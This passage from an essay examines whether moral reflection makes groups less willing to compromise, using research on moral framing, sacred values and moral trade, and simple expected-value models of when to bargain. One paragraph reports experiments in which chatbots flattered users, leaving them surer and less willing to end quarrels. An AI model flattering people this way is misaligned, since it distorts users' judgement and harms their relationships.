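Three experiments in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* come closer to showing a cause, because they changed how much people saw an issue as a moral one. The experiments had 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American participants, who read moral arguments against new technologies such as crime surveillance and hiring algorithms, nonmoral arguments against them, or neither. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral arguments also made their attitudes more moralised and less open to compromise. The nonmoral arguments made attitudes less moralised.

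Both messages turned people against the technologies, so opposition alone probably doesn't explain the reluctance to compromise. But the moral arguments may also have made people more certain, so even this design doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

Reflection could therefore also make compromise harder without reducing anyone's doubt. If Paul spends a year thinking about the ethics of hiring algorithms, he may start to see them as a moral issue rather than a technical one, and become less willing to bargain over them even if he is no surer of the answer.

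Moral arguments don't always harden people's views, however. *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States* (Hurst and Hurst, 2026) found, across four online studies on topics such as fracking bans, that asking people to come up with moral arguments for the side they opposed can moderate their views. Perhaps moral language hardens people mainly when it supports the side they are already on, or when nobody gives them the other side's moral case. The studies were about people's positions, so we can't tell whether participants also became more willing to strike a deal. A University of Cambridge project that will run until May 2027 is preparing an experiment on whether moralised policy debate makes political camps more hostile to each other (*Poralization by Moralization*, 2026).

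### Sacred values

Some people go beyond moral conviction and refuse to put a price on a value. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanging a sacred value for money or another ordinary good a taboo trade-off. In laboratory experiments, people asked to consider such exchanges tend to react with anger, but they may accept giving up one sacred value for another. In 2000, Tetlock and colleagues also found that people who had contemplated a compromise on a sacred value afterwards reaffirmed it more strongly, an effect the researchers called moral cleansing.

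Most of these experiments used North American students and made-up scenarios. Participants also adjusted their sacred commitments fairly easily, so some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred" and that people would give them up if offered enough in return.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this idea by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed people as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any trade-off on the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This described 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

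Each participant then responded to a hypothetical peace deal. A random third saw a basic deal that required a painful concession, another third saw the basic deal plus a material benefit, and the rest saw the basic deal plus a symbolic concession from the other side. The study used two sets of deals for each group, and these are examples.

| Group | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
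|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
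| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefits reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect. But absolutist settlers and students, who held the issue sacred, felt more anger and disgust at the deals with added benefits than at the basic ones, and supported violent opposition more. Absolutist refugees showed the same pattern.

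The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, although the researchers had chosen them to add no practical value. For example, Israel gains nothing tangible when Palestinians renounce the right to return if it is absorbing no refugees anyway. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters. Among absolutist refugees, the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack fell by about half, as did the odds of intense anger and disgust among students. Participants didn't think the deals with symbolic concessions were more likely to succeed, so they weren't just responding to better prospects for peace.

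Leaders have expressed similar attitudes. Ginges and colleagues report that Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, told them in 2006 that Israel should apologise for 1948 before the two sides discussed the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, told them that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Axelrod, combines similar interviews with the survey experiments and historical cases, and suggests ways to negotiate when sacred values are involved.

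Atran writes in a piece for the Library of Social Science (2018) that he, Ginges and Douglas Medin have also found, in studies with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, that material offers can backfire. This is some evidence that the results generalise, but it comes from the same research team, so it isn't an independent check. The peace deals were also hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real one.

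Random assignment shows the sweeteners caused the extra anger among absolutists. It doesn't show that holding a value sacred caused them to react differently from other people, because the researchers couldn't assign anyone a sacred value. Sacredness also isn't the same as certainty. Victoria can be sure that eating animals is wrong and still trade with Paul. A believer with doubts might refuse to sell a holy site at any price, perhaps partly because of those doubts.

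Fearon suggested that parties can usually settle an "indivisible" dispute by adding money, but these results show that doing so could backfire badly. Absolutists responded well, however, to an exchange in which each side gives up something it holds sacred, which is much closer to Ord's moral trade than to a bribe. If reflection leaves groups with more sacred values, they may still be able to bargain by offering concessions of this kind instead of money.

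### Would people accept a moral trade?

Pelc asked Americans about moral trades in two survey experiments in 2024. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. In the scenario, a friend suggested that they both give to a charity instead. Half the participants considered a trade between a Democrat and a Republican, and half considered one between a pro-choice and a pro-life donor. Participants could choose a children's hospital, an animal shelter or an environmental group as the charity.

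Eighty-six percent agreed to the party trade, and 73 percent agreed to the one about abortion. Pelc then asked everyone, including those who had agreed, for their main reason to think twice.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals on the basis of political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
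| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical concerns matter more than principled ones. That is true for party donations, where distrust and doubts about effectiveness account for more than twice as many answers as the two principled objections. The gap is much smaller for abortion, where three times as many people worried about betraying their beliefs as did for party donations. So principled objections seem to become more common as the issue becomes more morally charged, as we would expect from the research on moral conviction.

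Before presenting the trade, Pelc told half the participants about logrolling, in which members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to agree. He suggests the example may have reminded them of taboos against trading principles, in line with Tetlock's work. As evidence, he points out that the effect appeared among people who reasoned mainly about duties but not among those who reasoned mainly about consequences. But the second group was small and its estimate imprecise, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A simpler explanation is that many Americans dislike Congress.

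Pelc meant the second experiment to be harder. He surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days before the presidential election and replaced the popular charities with public parks. He varied whether the other person was a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the opposing party. Even so, 83 percent accepted.

Strong partisans were less willing to accept than moderate ones (78 percent versus 88 percent). The opponent's commitment made almost no difference. Pelc thinks two effects may have cancelled out, because a committed opponent offers a bigger moral gain but is also less pleasant to deal with. However, the bigger gain may not exist, since Pelc's equations don't predict it.

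Non-religious people were more willing to trade, and believers were less willing the more religion mattered to them. People who reasoned mainly about consequences were slightly more willing in the first experiment but not in the second.

These results are hard to reconcile with Ryan's, in which most people turned down real money rather than let the Tea Party have any. This is probably partly because Pelc's deals took money away from the opposing side, while Ryan's gave it some. Another reason is that the $100 at stake in Pelc's surveys was hypothetical, and people can easily give up an imaginary donation, especially if they would never have made it. Strong partisans, who are the most likely to make such donations in real life, were the least willing to trade.

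Pelc also tested whether a successful trade makes people friendlier to the other side. He asked participants whether some of the opposing party's points were valid, and whether they would like to do a paid online task with someone like their trading partner. A random half answered before hearing about the trade, and the other half answered after learning that the other person had agreed to it. The second group was slightly friendlier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a retitled version of the paper, Pelc is more optimistic and writes that trading may itself reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant. For now it seems safer to say that an imaginary trade has at most a small effect. Real trades that people repeat over several years, like the one between Victoria and Paul, might do more.

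### Humility and belief in a moral truth

If certainty makes people intransigent, then people who are more aware that they could be wrong should be more willing to compromise. Psychologists study this awareness as intellectual humility, which roughly means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and valuing what others know. Porter and Schumann found in 2018 that people who scored higher on it were more open to learning about opposing political views. In an experiment, they also found that encouraging people to think of intelligence as something that can grow increased their humility and, with it, their openness.

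That is some of the best evidence that a change in something like certainty can change how people treat disagreement. But someone who is willing to listen to an opponent may still be unwilling to concede half of what she wants. Humility also involves more than doubt, since someone can respect her opponents' intelligence and be curious about their reasons without becoming less sure of her own view.

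People's beliefs about the nature of morality may also matter. Goodwin and Darley reported in 2012 that people who saw a moral belief as objectively true were more closed to disagreement about it and thought worse of a person who disagreed. This fits Tomasik's concern that moral realists may feel entitled to impose the truth, but the finding is a correlation, and people may call a belief objective partly because they are sure of it. Goodwin and Darley also found that people saw a moral belief as more objective when they thought more people shared it. Groups that reflect separately and reach internal agreement might therefore come to see their conclusions as objective facts, whatever philosophical theory they started with.

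We can't tell from either finding whether realists who doubt their moral views are more accommodating than relativists who are sure of theirs. This comparison matters most for the argument about reflection, because reflection might change people's metaethics and their confidence at the same time.

### How people choose when they are unsure

Philosophers have written a great deal about how morally uncertain people should choose, but much less is known about how they actually choose. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, began with the more basic question of whether people without philosophical training distinguish moral doubt from factual doubt.

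Theisen and a colleague asked 265 people to describe a moral issue they were unsure about and to rate their doubts about it. The ratings fell into three groups: missing information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about values. In a second study, 402 people each judged eight scenarios. When the researchers made the facts less certain, factual doubt increased most, and when they made values conflict, moral doubt increased most. Each change also raised the other kind of doubt somewhat.

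The study also showed that doubt about values is distinct from being clear about what one's view is and from being sure that it is correct, which are two familiar components of attitude certainty. Victoria might be clear that she leans towards a ban while doubting that she is right. If researchers who study compromise measured all three separately, they would answer several of the objections to the work on moral conviction.

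Theisen then asked what people think they are unsure about. Philosophers who write on moral uncertainty usually have in mind an objective moral truth, but most of his participants didn't. In one study, participants most often interpreted moral doubt as having mixed feelings. In the next, which offered more sharply distinct answers, more than two thirds of responses treated it as doubt about personal or cultural values. When asked what they would hope to gain by resolving it, people most often said they would learn about themselves and their own views.

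If this is how most people understand their doubts, the argument from disagreement is weaker in practice than Kappel's example of Adele and Betty suggests. People with mixed feelings may still be flexible, but because they lose less by giving way rather than because they think they might be wrong.

This could still be consistent with Skitka's conclusion that people see their moral convictions as objectively true. People may think the moral questions they feel strongly about have objective answers, but treat the ones they are torn over as matters of personal values. If so, someone who resolved her doubts about a moral question through reflection might also come to see it as having an objective answer.

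In a third study, Theisen and another colleague gave 251 people accounts of wrongdoing and then told them that the wrongdoer had sincerely held a false moral view. The accounts varied in whether the wrongdoer had made a proper effort to examine that view and whether the moral evidence available to them was misleading. Overall, participants did not regard moral ignorance as an excuse. Theisen thinks this casts doubt on whether ordinary people believe moral uncertainty should affect decisions at all, which would put them closer to Harman's view than to that of Harman's opponents.

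That inference is fairly weak, because people can blame a stranger who was confidently wrong and still be careful when they are unsure themselves. But the finding has a worrying implication for toleration. Rawls hoped that citizens would see their opponents as reasonable people who had struggled with hard questions and reached different answers. If people make little allowance for sincere moral error, Victoria may accept that Paul is honest and thoughtful and still blame him just as much for eating steak.

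People often choose a middle course in moral dilemmas. Theisen discusses 2022 experiments by Guzmán and colleagues on cases where sacrificing some people would save more. Participants could sacrifice everyone necessary, no one, or some number in between. Many chose an intermediate option, and they adjusted their choices sensibly when the numbers of people at risk changed.

This resembles Susan's choice of the middle option for the medicine, but Theisen points out that it could have a different explanation. Some participants may have been sure that the middle option was right, because they thought both the duty not to kill and the number of lives saved should count. Others may have chosen it because they couldn't decide which extreme was right. Only the second group would stop compromising if they became certain of one of the extremes, and we can't tell from the experiments how large that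 group is.

### Has anyone changed certainty itself?

A survey could find that people who feel certain compromise less, even if certainty had no effect on their willingness to compromise. Suppose, for illustration, that people moralise half of all political issues. They accept a compromise on 30 percent of the moralised issues and 60 percent of the others, however certain they are, and they feel certain about 80 percent of the moralised issues and 40 percent of the others. Then they will accept a compromise on 40 percent of the issues they feel certain about and 52.5 percent of those they feel unsure about, a gap of 12.5 points that comes entirely from moralisation.

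To rule this out, researchers would have to lower the certainty of randomly chosen participants without much changing their position or their sense that the issue is moral, and then offer them a compromise that requires giving something up. None of the studies above did all of this. Porter and Schumann came close on the first part but measured openness rather than compromise. The experiments with moral and nonmoral messages measured compromise but changed how people framed the issue.

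The chatbot experiments by Cheng and colleagues are perhaps the closest evidence on whether certainty makes people less willing to compromise. Flattery from the chatbots left people surer that they were right and less willing to end a quarrel. But the chatbots' one-sidedness could explain that unwillingness even if certainty played no part.

Nobody has yet shown that lowering moral certainty causes people to compromise more. It is plausible, and the correlations mostly point that way, but the better experimental evidence is about moralisation and the kind of offer people receive. An experiment to test the effect wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who disagree about an issue such as animal testing, and show a random half of the pairs that their judgements change when they see the same cases in a different order. Everyone would then answer separate questions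 about how sure they were, how extreme their view was and how far they saw the issue as a moral one, before each pair negotiated over where to send a real donation. If the pairs who had been shown their inconsistency reached more deals than the others, while disagreeing and moralising the issue just as much, that would be good evidence for the first premise.

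## Should bargains be struck before or after reflection?

Nobody knows whether long reflection would make conflict more likely, or by how much. Groups with different values may still have to decide when to bargain with each other. They could bargain before or after reflecting, or do both in stages, making temporary agreements and revising them as they learn. They could also slow or limit reflection so that everyone stays morally uncertain.

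### How much risk is reflection worth?

Suppose a peaceful future is worth 50 points if people keep their present moral views, and 60 if they reflect and correct some of their mistakes. Without reflection, there is a 5 percent risk of a conflict that leaves a future worth 0, so the expected value is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If reflection raises the risk to r, the expected value is 60(1 − r), so reflection is worthwhile as long as r is below about 21 percent, roughly four times the original risk.

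Now suppose conflict would be much worse than nothing, at −100, perhaps because someone would carry out threats like Alice's. The expected value is then 47.5 − 5 = 42.5 without reflection and 60(1 − r) − 100r = 60 − 160r with it. Reflection is worthwhile only if r is below about 11 percent.

If conflict is worth C, reflection is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk of conflict by less than 9.5/(60 − C), where 9.5 is the 10-point gain multiplied by the 95 percent chance of peace. This limit is about 16 percentage points when C is 0, 6 when it is −100, and less than 1 when it is −1,000. So two groups can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether to reflect. If both expect reflection to raise the risk from 5 to 15 percent, a group that values conflict at 0 will favour reflection, while one that values conflict at −100 will oppose it.

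Groups can also disagree because they expect to do better or worse than others.

| The group's situation | Value of peace after reflection | Value of conflict | Highest risk at which reflection pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks conflict leaves nothing of value | 60 | 0 | 21% |
| Thinks conflict is a great evil | 60 | −100 | 11% |
| Expects to do fairly well in a conflict | 60 | 30 | 37% |
| Has a 70% chance of winning the argument | 68 | 0 | 30% |
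| Has a 30% chance of winning the argument | 52 | 0 | 9% |
| Small minority that may lose toleration | 50 | 0 | 5% |

In the two rows about winning the argument, a peaceful future is assumed to be worth 80 to a group if reflection brings others round to its view, and 40 if it moves them away from that view. Tomasik observes that people often think their own stance is obviously more sensible, so each side may expect an open exchange of views to favor it. Two opposed groups could both give themselves a 70 percent chance of winning and both support reflection, although at least one must be too optimistic. Other groups expect to lose. Tomasik mentions religions and cults that discourage their members from mixing with outsiders because the members might predictably stray.

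A small minority can have good reason to fear reflection even if it causes no fighting. Forethought's 2025 essay on convergence points out that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that a minority values highly but the majority doesn't especially value. Suppose a peaceful future after reflection is worth 60 to the minority if the majority still tolerates it, and 20 if the majority has become sure enough to stop. With a one-in-four chance of losing toleration, peace after reflection is worth 50 on average, which is no better than before. The minority should then oppose reflection if it adds any risk of conflict. Counting only wars would miss the minority's potential loss, because the minority is too weak to fight.

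### Reflecting first

People who understand ethics better should make better bargains and fewer irreversible mistakes. Some supporters of a long reflection would therefore wait for centuries, or even a million years, before settling space.

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson objects that societies change irreversibly all the time, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Ord, who supports a long reflection, guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson thinks that stopping all irreversible change would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear wars and pandemics, and would deserve the name "world government". He also expects people to get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal.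 If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

His objection is strongest against a reflection in which nearly everything stops. Humanity could instead postpone only a few decisions, such as who owns other star systems, and let the rest of life go on. This would also partly answer the concern in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

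But even a limited pause requires a bargain. Before reflecting, rival groups would have to agree not to seize territory or build decisive weapons while the others were thinking. Otherwise, they might find out who was winning before they finished reflecting, and lose the chance to insure each other.

Waiting can also change what people ask for. Forethought's 2025 essay notes that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results depending on when it is used. If great wealth pushed people towards linear preferences before they bargained, they would be much harder to satisfy.

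### Bargaining first

Besides providing insurance, early deals may win support from people who would withhold it if they knew how things would turn out. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of ways true information can do harm, describes this risk as an "unveiling hazard". Elites might stop supporting a social safety net if they knew that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it. Support for free speech might weaken if most people were sure that censors would never silence their own opinions.

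Moral certainty could have a similar effect, because Victoria's selfish reason to protect people who hold Paul's view lasts only as long as she thinks she might come to share it. Protections for dissenters are therefore a good candidate for an early agreement.

In Forethought's 2026 paper, the main objection to early deals is that people would make extremely important decisions before they were wise enough. Most societies don't let children marry or take on debt, even if they want to, because children may not understand what they are giving up. Adults who trade away a share of the long-term future might be in much the same position.

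A homeowner may regret buying insurance she never needs, but she has a better complaint if she later realises that she misunderstood the policy. Someone who bargains before reflecting might likewise sell her claim to future resources because she can't imagine what she would do with them, and then think of many uses. If human labour no longer paid much by then, she couldn't earn back what she had lost. People might also agree to a bargain because of moral mistakes that reflection would have corrected.

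If people strike bargains before they reflect, others could exploit their ignorance. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. The paper concedes that this danger affects any early sale of future resources, including sales unrelated to insurance. The danger is probably greatest for private individuals, since two great powers would both have experts to read the terms, although their leaders could still give away things their citizens would later want.

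A more serious problem is that a compromise mainly protects the people who negotiate it. In 1787, the delegates who wrote the US Constitution agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808. This helped keep the states together, but the enslaved people had no say. Victoria and Paul could likewise reach a deal that suited them both but was terrible for animals or for people who don't exist yet. Reflection is one of the few ways to discover that a bargain has left somebody out.

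### Does an old bargain bind people who have become sure?

Suppose Victoria has a credence of 0.6 that animals matter. She signs a permanent agreement not to ban meat, and in return Paul's side promises never to suppress her movement. Twenty years later, her credence is 0.99 and she has the votes for a ban, so keeping her word now seems to her like standing by during an atrocity.

She still has a strong reason to keep the agreement. She and Paul knew that one side might end up both confident and powerful, and they made the agreement to protect the other side if that happened. Paul wouldn't have signed if she could leave whenever she felt sure. She has also benefited from his side's restraint for twenty years.

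On the other hand, most people think that some promises don't bind, such as a promise to help with a murder. If Victoria is right about animals, she may have made such a promise. But Paul could say the same if he became certain that her movement was a menace, so an exception for anyone who is sure enough would make the agreement worthless. A narrower exception might work, in which either side could reopen the deal after finding out that it rested on a serious error, for example about how many animals it affected. Becoming surer would not be enough, because both sides had expected that it might happen.

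Later generations have a better case for ignoring an old bargain, because they never signed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Later generations do inherit the peace that a bargain secured, which may give them some duty to respect it. But Jefferson's point matters more if AI could enforce an agreement indefinitely, as Forethought expects, because a bad constitution might then last when such constitutions have usually worn out or fallen.

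### Tests, voiding rules and caps

Forethought's 2026 paper proposes several safeguards for early deals but says none is foolproof. One is to let people sign only if they can show they understand the stakes. Ideally, the test would also screen for good judgement. But people already disagree about how much understanding to require for organ donation or euthanasia, and a test of moral judgement would be even more contentious. For example, if Victoria's camp wrote the test, anyone who dismissed animal suffering might fail.

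Another safeguard is to cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but only in fairly extreme cases. The paper suggests that future rules could go further, or that the parties could include a clause voiding their deal if a future AI model judged it ill-conceived. The people most likely to make terrible deals are probably the least likely to agree to such a clause, so it might have to be compulsory.

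Rules for voiding deals also weaken the insurance, because whoever loses from a deal has a strong incentive to claim that it was a mistake. In the earlier example of the two powers, each valued an even chance of winning 10,000 units at only 100 units, and an even split would give each of them 5,000. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a judge will cancel the split and leave the winner with everything. The agreement is then worth about 1,900 units to each side, which is much less than 5,000 but still far more than the 100 units that having no agreement is worth.

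The paper considers a cap more robust. If people could stake no more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claims, no single mistake could ruin them. The cap would also limit the gains, but by very different amounts for different deals. Suppose the winning power has to give the loser only 10 percent of its resources, so it keeps 9,000 units and the loser ends up with about 1,000. Before knowing who will win, each side would value this deal at about 3,000 units, which is more than half the value of an even split. The first units transferred do most of the good because they save the loser from having almost nothing. A small transfer is also less tempting to withhold.

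A cap would do more damage to the deal between Ava and Ben, in which he promised her all his resources if moral realism was true, in exchange for something from her. If he could promise her only a tenth of them, she would gain about 49 points instead of about 495. A cap therefore suits bargains that protect people from disaster much better than bargains that concentrate resources where someone thinks they will do the most good.

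Another option is to limit early deals to who owns what and let everyone decide later how to use their share. This suits the problem because groups have to agree on shares before they know who will win, and they will probably use their shares better after reflecting. It won't satisfy people who think some uses are intolerable wherever they happen. The paper suggests also banning uses that others regard as major harms, but agreeing on what to ban would require groups to settle some of the moral questions they wanted to leave open.

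### Agreeing in stages

Temporary agreements let people correct their mistakes. The American compromise over importing slaves had an end date, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Forethought's 2025 essay on improving the future recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them, especially where nobody yet knows the right answer.

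One example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States had 60.1 percent of the voting shares under the interim agreements, though important decisions needed a supermajority. In return for quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States committed to negotiating definitive agreements later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends a similar interim arrangement for a coalition of countries developing the first artificial general intelligence.

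Intelsat was a fairly easy case, because no member could use a head start in satellites to take over everything else. In a contest that one side could win outright, the weaker side may have no bargaining power left when it is time to renegotiate.

The two sides could also waste a great deal competing to be the stronger one when new talks begin. In the contest model used earlier, if everything were open to renegotiation and the gap between winning and losing were 90 points, two evenly matched sides would each waste 22.5 points trying to get ahead. If the first agreement limited that gap to 9 points, each would waste 2.25. Temporary agreements should therefore include some permanent guarantees, such as a minimum share for each side.

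A known end date creates another problem. *Information Hazards* explains that people who cooperate over many rounds may stop if they know which round is the last. Each has a reason to cheat in the final round, so no one gains by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The Antarctic Treaty partly avoids both problems. Its text (printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975) contains no expiry date. After thirty years, certain members may call a review conference, and the treaty continues if none of them does. Under another article, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a territorial claim, so a country can't improve its legal position by building more bases before a review. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* reports that none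 of the seven countries with claims has renounced them, so the treaty has kept the peace without settling the dispute.

Two rivals could copy this rule by agreeing that gains made during the first agreement won't count in the next one. But the stronger side could ignore this rule, like any other, if it became powerful enough. Antarctica's resources have also been hard to exploit, so the treaty's parties have never had to resist the temptation that a galaxy's resources might offer.

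### Keeping people in doubt

If doubt restrains people, preserving it might seem safer. Governments could discourage large projects of moral inquiry, or ban the use of AI to speed them up.

Preserving doubt would leave moral mistakes uncorrected. If Americans had remained as unsure about slavery as many of them were in 1787, they might have avoided a civil war, but slavery would probably have lasted longer. In the break-even example, preserving doubt means giving up the 10 points that reflection adds to a peaceful future. That may be worthwhile for a group that thinks conflict would be catastrophic, but the victims of the uncorrected mistakes would bear much of the burden.

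Preserving moral doubt also wouldn't protect the deals that depend on uncertainty about power. Rival governments would have to slow their contest for power to keep those deals available.

It would also be hard to keep groups uncertain. A group that kept reflecting in secret might become certain while its rivals held back, and groups that admit to doubts can get worse terms, as B did when it accepted a tenth of the territory. A limit on reflection would therefore need its own treaty, and inspecting what people think about would be far more intrusive than inspecting missiles.

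Governments could instead try to preserve doubt by hiding good arguments or exaggerating the case for the other side. This would be dishonest, and anyone who discovered it might trust the authorities less and their own opinions more. Tomasik thinks moral realism is confused, and he compares promoting it in the hope of bringing people together to telling children about Santa so that they will behave. The trick works only for a while, especially with very intelligent people, who will probably have the most power over the future.

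Tomasik also discusses the closely parallel question of whether people cooperate better if they don't understand game theory. Under standard theory, players should cheat in a prisoner's dilemma they will face only once, yet some people cooperate by instinct. People also contribute less to shared projects when they are in a calculating frame of mind. But those who understand the theory can see how wasteful wars are, and can design side payments and other arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile. Tomasik accepts that if understanding made things worse overall, we might hope to keep people from learning game theory until the most dangerous moments had passed. He thinks it more likely that understanding helps, and expects rational agents to learn game theory eventually anyway, because those who don't will tend to lose resources.

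This only partly supports moral reflection. People can learn from game theory how to get along with opponents, whereas a moral argument may convince them that their opponents are monsters. The comparison does suggest that people could reorder their reflection rather than suppress it. They could study bargaining, the history of persecution and the unreliability of their own moral judgement before trying to settle who is right. This would be honest, because the evidence would support any doubts it added.

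### How the policies compare

The figures below extend the break-even example to all four policies. Those for peace and risk are invented and assume that the worry about reflection is correct. A permanent early bargain keeps the risk low but makes some mistakes impossible to fix, while a staged bargain allows more of them to be fixed but is less secure.

| Policy | Value of peace | Risk of conflict | Expected value if conflict is worth 0 | Expected value if conflict is worth −100 |
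|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve doubt | 50 | 5% | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Reflect first, bargain later | 60 | 15% | 51.0 | 36.0 |
| Permanent bargain, then reflect | 56 | 6% | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| Bargain and reflect in stages | 59 | 9% | 53.7 | 44.7 |

A group that values conflict at 0 prefers stages, while a group that values it at −100 prefers to lock in the terms. The second group would rather stay in doubt than reflect without a deal. Different assumptions would change these rankings. If reflecting first raised the risk only to 9 percent, it would be the best policy for the first group. If a permanent bargain's mistakes cancelled more than about 6 of the 10 points that reflection adds, the first group would rather reflect first than sign it.

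Forethought's 2026 paper also favours a middle course, in which societies allow the most promising kinds of early deal first and add others gradually. A reasonable version would settle minimum shares and protections for minorities early and permanently, and leave most other questions open to review.

Some groups would find this much easier to accept than others. People who would be content with a comfortable life in one galaxy need only a tiny guaranteed share, and Forethought's 2025 essay notes that giving it to them would use very little of the cosmos's resources. They should sign early, while they don't know whether they will have any power later. People with linear views have less reason to sign because they don't need insurance. If they are also confident of winning, the others may have to offer them a great deal to sign early.
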